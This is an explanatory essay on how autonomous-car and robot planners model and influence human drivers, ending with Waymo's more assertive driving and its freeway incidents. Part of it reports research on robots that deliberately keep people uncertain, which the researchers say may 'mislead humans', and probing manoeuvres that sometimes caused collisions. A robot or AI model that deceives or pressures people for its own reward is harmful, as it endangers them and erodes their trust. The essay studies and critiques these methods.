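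In the first test, the extra term penalized the square of the person's speed. The autonomous car moved in front of people and they braked, whereas in the control condition they kept speeding up (F(1, 160) = 228.54). F compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, and would be close to 1 if the car's behaviour made no difference. In the second test, the term rewarded the person's position to the left or right. The car started ahead of the person in the same lane and then straddled two lanes, and people went round it on the intended side (F(2, 227) = 55.58). In the third, the car was meant to get the person to go first at an intersection. It backed up slightly, and significantly more people crossed ahead of it (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, where anything above 3.84 would be rare by chance).

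The planner made the car back up because the modelled driver would respond by going ahead. Nobody had programmed the car to use this manoeuvre as a signal. All three tests are examples of influence, in which the robot's actions change human behaviour in a way that raises the robot's reward.

Real people moved in the planned direction, but their driving differed in detail from what the model predicted. Sadigh plotted it beside the driving of a simulated person who follows the model exactly, and the two differed in both the braking and the lane-changing tests. The statistics are better evidence that the effects are real than of how large they are, and the 160, 227 and 129 reflect repeated trials by the same ten people.

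The study is also limited because its two conditions differed in the car's objective, not in how the car modelled the driver. The results show that a car can get people to slow down, change lanes or go first when its objective rewards it for doing so, but not that a car with a non-reactive model would have done worse at an ordinary task. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) made that comparison and reports that the car was more efficient when it accounted for the driver's response in its planning than when it treated her as a moving obstacle.

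The safety of the plans is more doubtful. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this work for the US National Academies, describes them as more assertive, more efficient and often safer. But the three tests measured speed, position and who crossed first, and the dissertation says the planner needs more emphasis on safety before it goes on a road. The planner also handles only one human driver at a time.

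### Who gains from the merge

In the braking test, the person lost speed and got nothing for it. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, object that a planner of this kind maximizes only the car's own reward, while people often slow down to let others in. They studied a harder manoeuvre, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes before the road ends. Their planner maximizes a mixture of the two rewards:

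joint reward = α × car's reward + (1 − α) × human's reward

With α = 1 the car plans only for its own benefit, and with α = 0 only for the human driver's. In a simulator study, 21 people drove with the keyboard against cars with six values of α. They changed lanes fastest when α was 0.6, significantly faster than when it was 1. The autonomous car also merged sooner with a balanced α, so in this task α = 1 was not best for the car either. Bansal and colleagues did not run Sadigh's planner itself, but they argue that in their task it reduces to the α = 1 case.

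Another remedy keeps the best-response model but penalizes the car, in its reward, for inconveniencing the driver. In the simulations in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a car without the penalty cut in with a small gap and made the driver brake. As the penalty grew, the car left a larger gap, and when the driver was approaching faster, it slowed down and merged behind her.

These changes affect how the car uses its influence. They don't correct wrong predictions about the driver, so a car designed to be courteous can still pull out in front of someone who won't brake.

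### Seeing a merge and forcing one

An engineer could try to avoid hand-built reward functions by learning drivers' responses from traffic recordings. In these recordings, drivers nearly always yield when another car completes a merge, but completing the merge may not be what makes them yield.

Suppose the recordings contain 100 attempts to merge. Each time, the merging driver edges over and watches. In 60 cases the driver behind slows down, and the merging driver goes ahead. In the other 40 she doesn't, and he drops back. Software that looks up the completed merges finds that the driver behind yielded in all 60. Now suppose an autonomous car decides in advance to edge over and go ahead whatever happens. When the driver behind chooses whether to slow down, she has seen only the edging over, as in the recordings, so she slows down 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the car moves into the space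 she occupies.

The first figure is a conditional probability, P(she yields | the car merges). The second is an interventional probability, written P(she yields | do(the car merges)) in causal inference. They differ because the merging drivers in the recordings were themselves reacting. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that planners need the second figure, but that models trained to predict other vehicles' motion from a car's recorded future path learn the first.

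Tang and colleagues showed the difference with two simulated cars approaching a point where their paths cross. Both start 15 metres away, the human car at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot would normally give way. Instead, it accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. According to the conditional distribution, the human driver always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carried out the plan in simulation, the human driver sometimes did not yield, and when she did, she started braking much later than predicted. Conditioning on the robot's whole path amounts to assuming that she knew it beforehand.

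The researchers then tested Trajectron++, a widely used prediction network, for the same error on recordings of real traffic. They divided the car's next six seconds into three parts and measured how much each part improved the network's predictions of other road users during the first two seconds. Nothing the car does later can affect those two seconds, so the second and third parts should not have helped. By one measure of error, each helped about a third as much as the first part.

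The cause was a single route by which the car's whole future path entered the network. When Tang and colleagues blocked it, the later contributions fell to almost zero. But knowing the car's path then improved one standard score by only 4.8%, down from 13.4%. The faulty network scores better on recordings because nobody in them forced a merge. The 10% gain that Tolstaya and colleagues found is open to the same doubt.

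Sadigh's planner avoids part of this problem because the automated cars in her demonstrations followed routes fixed in advance, rather than waiting for the human driver to make room. Her study was also an intervention, since the experimenter decided what the car would try to do. It is good evidence that pulling in front of people makes them brake, at least in a simulator. But the planner still models the driver as knowing the car's plan in advance, the same unrealistic assumption that Tang and colleagues found in conditional prediction. In their example, this assumption mattered even in a two-second encounter, though the robot car was doing something a driver would not expect.

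A more recent planner, *INTERACT* (2026), adapts an existing predictor, SMART, so that its predictions depend on the car's planned movements. Because SMART generates movements one step at a time, software can fix the car's steps and let the model predict everyone else's from what has happened so far. Tang and colleagues similarly suggested training one model of all the road users together, then fixing the car's movements in it.

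### Drivers who do not respond as predicted

The best-response model can also be wrong about what drivers do when no other car is forcing them to react. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) compared a close copy of Sadigh's driver model with real highway driving. Only 40% of the copy's predictions had the right manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead. The researchers learned weights for individual drivers, so the errors did not come simply from using one person's weights for everybody.

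Siebinga and colleagues did not test how these errors would affect a car that uses the model, and they accept that an inaccurate model may be good enough for a particular controller. They also warn against judging a model by the average distance between its predictions and the recorded path. A predicted path can be close on average and still pass through a vehicle in the next lane.

The most dangerous case is a driver who hasn't noticed the car, since she cannot best-respond to something she hasn't seen. In Sadigh's dissertation, the car handles this by estimating the driver's reward weights, θ, as it drives. The driver is modeled as either attentive or distracted. The attentive type has the weights learned from the demonstrations, and the distracted type has the same weights except for a lower penalty on closeness to other cars. The car updates the probability of each type after each human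 action. The task is then a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state.

Simply watching may tell the car very little. If it stays in its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers both carry on as before. Suppose instead that it nudges towards the woman's lane, and that an attentive driver brakes with probability 80% and a distracted one with probability 20%. Starting from even odds, the car becomes 80% sure that she is attentive if she brakes, and 80% sure that she is distracted if she doesn't. Sadigh's planner seeks out such actions by adding a bonus to the car's reward:

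reward with bonus = λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) + ordinary reward

Here uncertainty means the entropy of the car's probabilities, which is highest when the odds are even. The parameter λ sets how much the car will give up for information.

Eight people drove in the simulator, either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. On average, the car estimated a 0.66 probability that drivers were attentive when they were watching the road and 0.34 when they were playing. Its estimates were more accurate in both cases when it probed than when it only observed. To probe at an intersection, for example, it inched forward, then stopped or even backed up if the person seemed distracted. But Sadigh reports that while probing, the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even collided with it, because its ordinary reward did not weigh safety heavily enough.

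Representing distraction as a low penalty for collisions is also odd. A driver looking at her phone minds a crash as much as anyone, but she doesn't know a car is there. The two descriptions give similar predictions until she looks up. Then she brakes hard, while the modeled driver still cares little about a collision. Sadigh notes that the same driver's style can change when a phone distracts her, yet the POMDP keeps her reward fixed.

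Other planners classify drivers by how they reason. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a car that infers whether a driver is a cautious "level-1" type or an aggressive "level-2" type, who expects others to be cautious. In simulation, the car merged ahead of the level-1 driver and behind the level-2 driver.

All these methods choose among types that an engineer has listed, and a real driver may fit none of them. Confidence monitoring can detect this by treating the rationality coefficient β as unknown and estimating it together with the person's goal. Suppose the model gives braking a one-point advantage over not braking. The predicted probability that the driver brakes is then 95% with β = 3 and 50% with β = 0. If the two values start equally likely and she fails to brake once, the probability of β = 0 rises to 91%.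 After a second failure it is 99%. The robot has learned that its model does not explain her behavior, though not what she is doing, so its predictions spread out and it can leave more room. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a Berkeley dissertation, develops a monitor of this general kind and links it to planning, so that a robot adapts its movements to its confidence in its model.

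It is not obvious what the robot should do when its confidence drops. In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the same signal for nearly the opposite purpose. In their task, a person and a robot each head for one of a few goals. If no goal explains the person's movements well, the robot treats her as undecided and tries to steer her towards the goal that is best for the team. Otherwise it avoids changing her mind. This is sensible when the person and the robot both know all the goals and a separate safety controller limits how the robot may move. On a road, a driver whose movements the car's model can't explain may not have seen the car, and trying to influence her would then be a mistake.

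Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, plan for people who take no account of the robot. They model a person who wants to reach her goal with little effort and to keep away from the robot, and they multiply the term for keeping away by a coefficient of 1 or 0. The coefficient is 1 for a "concerned" person and 0 for an "unconcerned" one, who behaves as though the robot were not there, either because she hasn't noticed it or because she leaves safety to it, as drivers may learn to do after many encounters. The unconcerned case is the non-reactive human model again, and the robot works out which case applies by watching the person.

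The robot keeps the predicted chance of a collision below 5%, weighting both possibilities by their current probability. To allow for random behaviour, it gives half the weight in its prediction to actions picked without regard to any goal. The researchers tried the method on a small wheeled robot with a person walking towards it. The robot recognized both kinds of behaviour, and it deviated 62% more from the most direct route with an unconcerned person than with a concerned one.

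The method assumes that the robot already knows everything else about the person's reward, and it benefits from a slow encounter. The robot and the person started 10 metres apart and would have needed about 12 seconds to meet at the robot's top speed and the model's normal walking pace. The robot updated its estimate twice a second, so it could make about 25 observations in that time. The two-car encounter that Tang and colleagues simulated lasted two seconds, which would allow only four observations at that rate.

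## Drivers who meet the same robot many times

An autonomous car that takes the same road every morning may repeatedly merge in front of the same driver. The leader-follower planner predicts the same reaction every time. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested repeated interactions with real people and found that the robot's influence on them faded.

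A version of the non-reactive assumption fails here. The planner models how the woman responds to the car within one merge, but not how her behavior changes from one merge to the next, so nothing the car does today changes the prediction of how she will drive tomorrow. The fixed-reward assumption can still hold, because she wants to get to work quickly and without a crash every morning.

### How the influence wore off

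Sagheb and colleagues gave a simulated car a leader-follower planner and rewarded it for slowing the human driver down without a collision. The drivers earned points for getting further along the road, staying on it and avoiding collisions. Each met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised alone until they reached expert scores, so that later gains would not just reflect learning to use the simulator. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass.

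Both groups yielded less by the end. In all three settings, the ten drivers got significantly further in their last encounter than in their first. The reported t-value of 5.95, pooled over 30 first-and-last pairs, implies an average gain of about 1.1 standard deviations. That is large, but the 30 pairs came from only ten people. The gain was smallest on the highway (about 0.8) and largest at the roundabout (about 1.8). Online participants passed the car more often by the end on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout they had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

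These drivers had a strong reason to work out how to beat the car, because it lost reward whenever they gained speed. The study didn't test a car that merges because its lane is ending and then drives off. Such a car inconveniences the person behind it very little and might provoke less resistance.

People also learn to take advantage of a car that isn't programmed to slow them down. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had online participants drive towards a one-lane bridge while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other side. Whoever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the car was cautious and backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it. Sixteen of the 18 people in this group took the car's right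 of way at least once in 20 rounds, and all 16 did it again, including one who called the car "completely submissive".

### A driver who yields less each time

Suppose the woman yields with probability 0.9 the first time the car forces a merge, and each forced merge lowers this probability by 0.1. If she yields, the car saves 10 seconds compared with waiting for a gap. If she doesn't, it has to brake and drop back, which costs it 20 seconds. When she yields with probability p, the average saving is

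10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This comes to 7 seconds at 0.9, 4 at 0.8 and 1 at 0.7. From 0.6 downwards, forcing the merge loses time on average.

| Planner | Merges forced in ten mornings | Average total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.9 forever | 10 | −65 seconds |
| Assumes her average so far | 6 | −3 seconds |
| Tracks the decline | 3 | 12 seconds |

The first planner predicts that it will save 70 seconds, but it loses 65. The second learns from experience, but it treats every morning as evidence about a driver who doesn't change. Her probability of yielding averages 70% over the first five merges, so the planner estimates that a sixth is worthwhile, even though the probability has already fallen to 40%.

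A planner can track the decline and still fail to plan for it. Suppose roadworks will close the car's lane on the last three mornings, when a successful merge will save 40 seconds instead of 10. A planner that tracks the decline but considers only the current morning forces the first three merges and saves 12 seconds. By the time the roadworks begin, her probability of yielding has fallen to 0.6, and the last three merges save 30 seconds, for a total of 42. A planner that looks ahead waits for a gap on the first seven mornings. It then forces the last three merges, when her probability of yielding is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and saves 84 seconds. Forcing one extra merge earlier would have saved at most 7 seconds and reduced the later savings by 18.

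### A hidden strategy and a hidden rule

Both of the better planners were told how the woman changes. A real robot has to work this out, and the framework that Sagheb and colleagues published in 2025 describes how. It gives the human model two hidden parts. The strategy, z, determines how she acts now, for instance defensively or aggressively. The rule, w, determines how she changes her strategy in response to the robot. An example is to slow down if the car merges and accelerate otherwise. With x, r and h again standing for the shared state, the robot's action and the human's action, the model is

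h = π(x, z)

next z = S(x, r, h, z; w)

next w = L(x, r, h, w)

In the merging example, z is whether the woman will yield this morning and w is her current probability of yielding. L is the rule that lowers that probability by 0.1 after each forced merge.

The robot observes the state and the actions but not z or w, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each combination of z and w. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to two possibilities. In the first, the woman yields with probability 0.9 every time. In the second, her probability of yielding starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 after each forced merge. She yields to three forced merges and then refuses the fourth. The probability of this sequence is 0.073 for the steady driver and 0.202 for the changing one, so the robot now assigns a probability of 73% to the woman being the changing driver.

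Finally, the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over all the encounters still to come. When it evaluates a forced merge, it considers the time saved today, how the merge will change the driver, and what it will learn from her response. Formally, this is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. Sagheb and colleagues solved it approximately by simulating many possible futures.

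In one simulation, w represented the driver's role. Each driver began as a follower, who responded to the car. She became a leader, who expected the car to respond to her, once it had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters. A crash made her a follower again. Over 100 encounters, a car using the framework slowed these drivers more than the leader-follower planner did, and had fewer collisions. But its model already contained the two roles that the simulated drivers switched between. Designers must choose what z and w stand for, and if they guess wrong about real drivers, the framework will predict poorly.

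The robot's aim need not conflict with the person's. Tian and colleagues model how a person learns to operate a robot arm, then plan with that model to help the person improve.

### Earlier methods as special cases

The framework reduces to the leader-follower planner when z is the robot's own plan and w is removed. The driver knows this plan in advance and best-responds to it. The robot knows it too, so nothing is hidden, which leaves the two-layer calculation that Sadigh's car performs.

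Another simplification keeps z hidden but holds w constant, and assumes that the robot will find out everything hidden at the next step. Probing then has no benefit, so the robot can act on a single best guess about the person's strategy. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) had already developed a method of this kind in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, where the robot learns the strategies itself.

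Their method trains two neural networks together. An encoder compresses the robot's record of the last encounter into a few numbers, which serve as z. A decoder uses z to predict what the robot will experience in the next encounter, including its reward. Through this training, z comes to represent whatever about the other player matters for the next encounter, so nobody has to list the possible strategies. The robot also learns a policy that takes z as an input and maximizes reward over many encounters. It therefore learns to lead the other player to a strategy that earns the robot more reward next time.

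Xie and colleagues tested a robot arm that learned to model its opponent's strategy in air hockey. The opponent, another robot arm, always aimed away from where the first had last blocked. The learning robot blocked 91% of the final 100 shots, compared with 44% for a robot that did not model strategies. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, it got its opponent to shoot left 41% of the time, compared with the third expected if shots were spread evenly. Against a human expert, a version that predicted shots but did not try to influence them blocked 29 of 40, while the robot without a strategy model blocked 18. The full version was too brittle for people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which fails when a shot is slightly off. The expert also aimed by the same rule as the robot opponent, so the match did not test how people adapt on their own.

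Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, objected that this method assumes everyone changes strategy by the same rule. Their robot learns several rules and infers which one applies. In a virtual game of tag with 22 people, it caught them 37% more often over 15,000 rounds than Xie and colleagues' method did. In Parekh and Losey's model, a person's rule can change, but only at random, whatever the robot does. The 2025 framework lets the robot's behaviour change the rule. In simulations, a robot using this framework influenced people more often than Parekh and Losey's did.

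The distinction between strategies and rules depends partly on how the model is written. The framework's function L never changes, so it also assumes a fixed pattern, one level higher. If z included the number of merges the car had forced so far, a model with a constant rule could reproduce the woman's decline exactly. A separate rule is useful mostly because a designer can specify a few plausible ways for people to change, and the robot can choose among them within a few dozen encounters. The tag robot, which started without such options, played almost 700 rounds per person.

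### Making the robot harder to anticipate

If people stop yielding because they know what the robot will do, it might keep its influence by becoming less predictable. Sagheb and colleagues tried several ways of doing this in 2022, the simplest being to add random noise to the car's steering and acceleration. The most successful in simulation was to keep people unsure whether the robot cares about avoiding a collision:

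new reward = ordinary reward + λ × the person's uncertainty after this encounter

The extra term works like Sadigh's bonus for probing, except that this robot tries to increase the person's uncertainty instead of reducing its own. The researchers acknowledge that such a robot may "mislead humans".

In the test, 11 people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a drone flew across their path. Each person met the drone 25 times under each of two controllers. The leader-follower controller made the drone back off whenever someone came within a set distance. The other controller switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one, and the drone spent significantly less time in reverse.

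This evidence is weaker than it looks. The leader-follower drone spent more time backing up in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the study does not establish that the drone's influence on people declined. Some of the advantage could also come from how the drone itself moves. A drone that sometimes holds its course until a person is very close may reverse less even if the person walks exactly as before.

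The driving study in the 2025 paper is a better test. Twenty people each encountered a car 180 times, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each of three planners: the leader-follower planner, the same planner with added noise, and the full framework. The full framework held people back more than either alternative in both settings. It also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy planner. Drivers rated it the hardest to predict and said they changed their own driving more in response to it. Noise alone did not have this effect, probably because drivers can still tell whether a slightly wobbling car will give way.

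The study had only 20 drivers, all college-age people from around one university, and 16 of them were men. The statistical tests treat 600 trials as separate observations even though they came from 20 people, so the results look more certain than they are. Each encounter began as soon as the last one ended, and people may adapt differently to a car they pass once a day. Drivers who misjudged the simulated car only lost points. On a real road, someone who cannot tell whether a car will stop might yield more readily, or might stay well away from it.

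### What it costs the person

Much earlier work in robotics had the opposite aim of making robots easier to understand. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two ways a robot's motion can be understandable. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer work out the goal. The two can conflict. An arm that swings wide to the left makes it obvious which of two cups it is reaching for, but the movement is unexpected. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that motion with these qualities improved performance on a physical task shared with a person, as well as ratings such as trust and comfort. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still treats both as part of what makes a robot's behaviour intelligible. A robot that hides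 whether it wants to avoid a collision is neither predictable nor legible.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) measured the downside in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. Several of them had also worked on the 2025 framework. Thirty people in a simulator each drove through 20 merges with three versions of a car. The transparent version showed drivers that it would accommodate them, and the influential version kept them unsure. The adaptive version was transparent by default, but became unpredictable if fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

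Drivers learned to exploit the transparent car and got further against it as the merges went on. The adaptive and influential cars held them back about equally well. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for trust was 5 for the transparent car, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the influential one. For comfort, the ratings were 5, 4 and 2. Drivers therefore preferred the adaptive car to the constantly unpredictable influential one, but still trusted it much less than the transparent one. Mun and colleagues also tested the adaptive method on a real electric vehicle, which got in front of a human-driven vehicle in a series of ten merges.

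The trust question was about whether the car would behave safely, so the answers do not show whether drivers also thought the car was treating them unfairly. One judgment can change without the other. In an experiment in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), a robot's predictability affected people's trust in its performance but had no significant effect on their moral trust in it.

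### Firm but predictable

None of the three cars was both assertive and easy to predict. Mun and colleagues tried that combination in simulation, and the simulated drivers got as far against it as they did against the accommodating car. They concluded that people exploit a car's predictability, whether the car is assertive or accommodating. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure what the car would do and aggressive once sure, even if they were sure it would not give way, so the result largely follows from the programming. A real driver who is certain that a car will not give way might let it in.

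Cooper and colleagues tested something closer to this on people. In their experimental group, the self-driving car obeyed the right of way and honked when someone forced it to yield. In the next round, the car took the bridge first and blocked it for about 18 seconds, so that the person could earn no more than two cents. If the person then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating. Of the 31 people who took the car's right of way at least once, 14 never did so again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group. The horn may have contributed to this, because without it participants did not understand why the car behaved as it did.

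This car keeps its influence because people can predict it, which is the opposite of the remedy Sagheb and colleagues proposed. It would be hard to use on a road because it would have to recognize a driver it had met before, and blocking her for 18 seconds would also delay everyone behind her.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, also favour clarity. They reward a robot for keeping its partner's strategy the same from one encounter to the next, as when a volleyball player steps back so that her teammate knows to take the ball. This made learning easier in a range of simulated tasks, but they did not test it on people. It also helps only if the partner settles on a strategy that suits the robot, and a driver might instead settle on never letting the car in.

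All these experiments pair one robot with one person at a time. In the 2025 framework, each additional person adds another hidden strategy and another hidden rule, and Sagheb and colleagues say it is not yet clear which simplifications would keep the problem manageable. In traffic, most drivers a car meets are also new to it, but they may have already learned how such cars behave by meeting others running the same software. The car would still start with the estimates for a first encounter.

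## Robotaxis and the people around them

Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so people who have met one know roughly what to expect from the rest. Google had trouble with other drivers long before it had a fleet. In a 2009 test, one of its cars couldn't get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, and they kept inching forward (*Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, The Irish Times, reprinting a New York Times report from September 2015).

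The drivers may have been treating the car as they would any other. People inch forward against one another too, and hold back when someone else moves off confidently. The car waited for the other drivers to stop completely, which they were never going to do while it waited. This is a clear example of the non-reactive assumption. The fixed-reward assumption did no harm, because everyone wanted to get through the junction quickly the whole time. Google's remedy was to have the car inch forward too and watch for signs that the others would let it go, much as Sadigh's car later did to find out whether a driver was paying attention.

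The same report describes a case that didn't involve a driverless car. Bill Windsor, a safety expert at the insurer Nationwide, took a road trip in a Volvo whose cruise control kept the recommended distance from the car ahead. This left enough room for a car in the next lane to squeeze in, and drivers often tried. They probably didn't know that software was maintaining the gap. To show that people change their behaviour because a vehicle is driverless, a study has to separate the effect of what the vehicle does from the effect of what people believe about it.

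### The crossing game

Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built a theory on that belief. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarizes a paper that appeared in a planning journal's 2018 volume. He treats crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first and a collision is the worst result for both.

Take a woman at a crossing without a signal as a car approaches. With invented numbers, giving way costs 5 points, and if both wait, each loses 8 while they sort out who goes. A collision costs her 100,000 points and the car's side 20,000. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

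| | Car drives on | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| She walks | −100,000, −20,000 | 0, −5 |
| She waits | −5, 0 | −8, −8 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes. In one she walks and the car stops, and in the other she waits and the car drives on. Whether she should walk depends on p, the probability that the car will not stop. Her expected loss is 100,000p if she walks and 5p + 8(1 − p) if she waits, which is a little under 8 when p is small. She should walk if p is below about 1 in 12,500.

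A human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. If the pedestrian thinks the chance p that the car fails to stop is 1 in 1,000, she loses 100 points on average by walking, so she waits. If she thinks p is one in a million for a robotaxi, she loses a tenth of a point on average, so she walks. Her rewards are the same in both cases and only her belief about the car differs, so the model can still assume fixed rewards. The roles in the merging planner's game are also reversed, because she now commits to a plan and the car best-responds to it.

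Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity", in UC Santa Cruz's words. He thought this could make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but that slow travel through them could put people off automated cars. In his scenario for 2050, Manhattan and San Francisco are gridlocked.

The argument holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. According to The Drive, Millard-Ball himself pointed out that a slow rollout would leave people unsure, so they might keep waiting until a car had clearly seen them. This matters less for a Waymo, which anyone can recognize by the sensors on its roof. Mixed traffic is a bigger obstacle, because on a street with two lanes going the same way, the robotaxi may stop while the human driver beside it carries on. In that case, p for the whole crossing is again close to its value for human drivers. The game also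 leaves out traffic law and ordinary courtesy, which keep some people on the kerb even when they are sure they could cross.

Researchers can estimate the payoffs instead of inventing them. Camara et al. (2021) inferred the parameters of a game between a pedestrian and an automated car from how people crossed a street in virtual reality.

### Drivers who expect to be let in

In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulator to vary what 17 people believed about other cars while all the cars drove identically. Each participant waited at a stop sign while a line of cars passed at 50 kilometres per hour. One gap was wide enough to merge into, but merging would make the next car brake. At half the intersections that car was automated, and the researchers had told participants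 that automated cars were defensively programmed to avoid collisions.

| | Merged in front of automated car | Merged in front of human driver |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| Time limit, with a cash reward | 89.0% | 69.4% |

Under time pressure, people merged in front of the automated car about 20 percentage points more often (p = 0.002). Without time pressure, they did so slightly less often (23 of 85 against 29 of 85), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

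The crossing game predicts something like this. If being in a hurry makes every delay four times as bad for the woman at the crossing, she will accept a risk of 1 in 3,125 instead of 1 in 12,500, and a reputation for caution can affect her decision in cases where she would otherwise have waited. The p-value overstates the certainty, though, since only 17 people made the 168 decisions. The participants were also mostly young and academic, and nobody could get hurt.

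In the study by Trende and colleagues, participants took advantage of the car because the experimenters had told them it was cautious. In the bridge experiment by Cooper and colleagues, people found this out for themselves. Neither result shows how often this happens on a real street, where a driver has to notice that another car is automated, remember how such cars behave, and be in enough of a hurry to risk a minor collision.

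### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, was known for years for very cautious driving. Its cars waited at a stop sign if another car arrived at the same moment, and they reliably let people in. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that this had changed by late 2025. At a multilane four-way stop in San Francisco, a Waymo set off with the car beside it to avoid waiting its turn. Other Waymos changed lanes in a tunnel where a local driver had never seen anyone do that.

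Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for operating at scale in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, Waymo's cars now go round a delivery truck blocking the lane, crossing a double yellow line if necessary, as a human driver would.

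His colleague David Margines gave another reason in 2025. Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco* quotes him as saying that Waymo had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destination in reasonable time. Instead, he said, "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". This is plausible at a four-way stop, where other drivers expect a car to go when its turn comes and can't easily tell what it will do if it hesitates.

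Neither manager said that people had been exploiting the cars. Bindley, not the company, compares the old Waymos to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of. Waymo's stated reasons are about blocked streets and confused drivers, and they would hold even if nobody had ever cut in front of a Waymo on purpose.

Passengers and pedestrians noticed the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown because they got stuck, once for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now finds them at least as capable as an Uber driver. Marc Schreiber was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was out of its way on a crosswalk. He concluded that the company had made the programming more aggressive.

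If enough pedestrians draw Schreiber's conclusion, their estimate of p will rise and more of them will wait. But although a robotaxi can take its turn promptly and pull away as soon as someone is clear, it will still brake for a person who steps out in front of it, and anyone who understands that can keep crossing. Firmness is more likely to work on other drivers, who risk a delay or a damaged bumper rather than their lives. Counting how often people cut in front of Waymos before and after the change would help settle this in a way that riders' anecdotes cannot.

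The new style didn't entirely solve the old problem. In May 2026, readers who wrote to Axios for *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still described cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles and caused traffic jams.

The cars have also broken rules. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped one for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but had no driver to ticket. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had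 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its markets. This was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The evidence doesn't support blaming all of this on the assertive programming. California's stated reason was that Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones, and a car that doesn't recognize a closed lane will enter it whether or not it is programmed to drive assertively.

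The incident on Highway 280 has more to do with how the car models people. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says that he had no idea what was happening when he first met one, but he could see that the officer wanted something, so he stayed behind. The officer is the leader in a leader-follower game, and the other drivers are supposed to follow. The Waymo instead tried to drive past, much as it might pass any slow vehicle. On 20 November, Waymo recalled its software over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. At those intersections, too, the right move depends on what someone wants drivers to do.

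### Rear-end crashes

If driverless cars brake in ways that surprise other drivers, those drivers should rear-end them more often. Early crash counts seemed to fit this prediction. Fortune (2015) reported that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, and suggested over-cautious driving as a possible cause. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 14 actual and two simulated rear-end collisions, and in all but one the other vehicle hit the Waymo.

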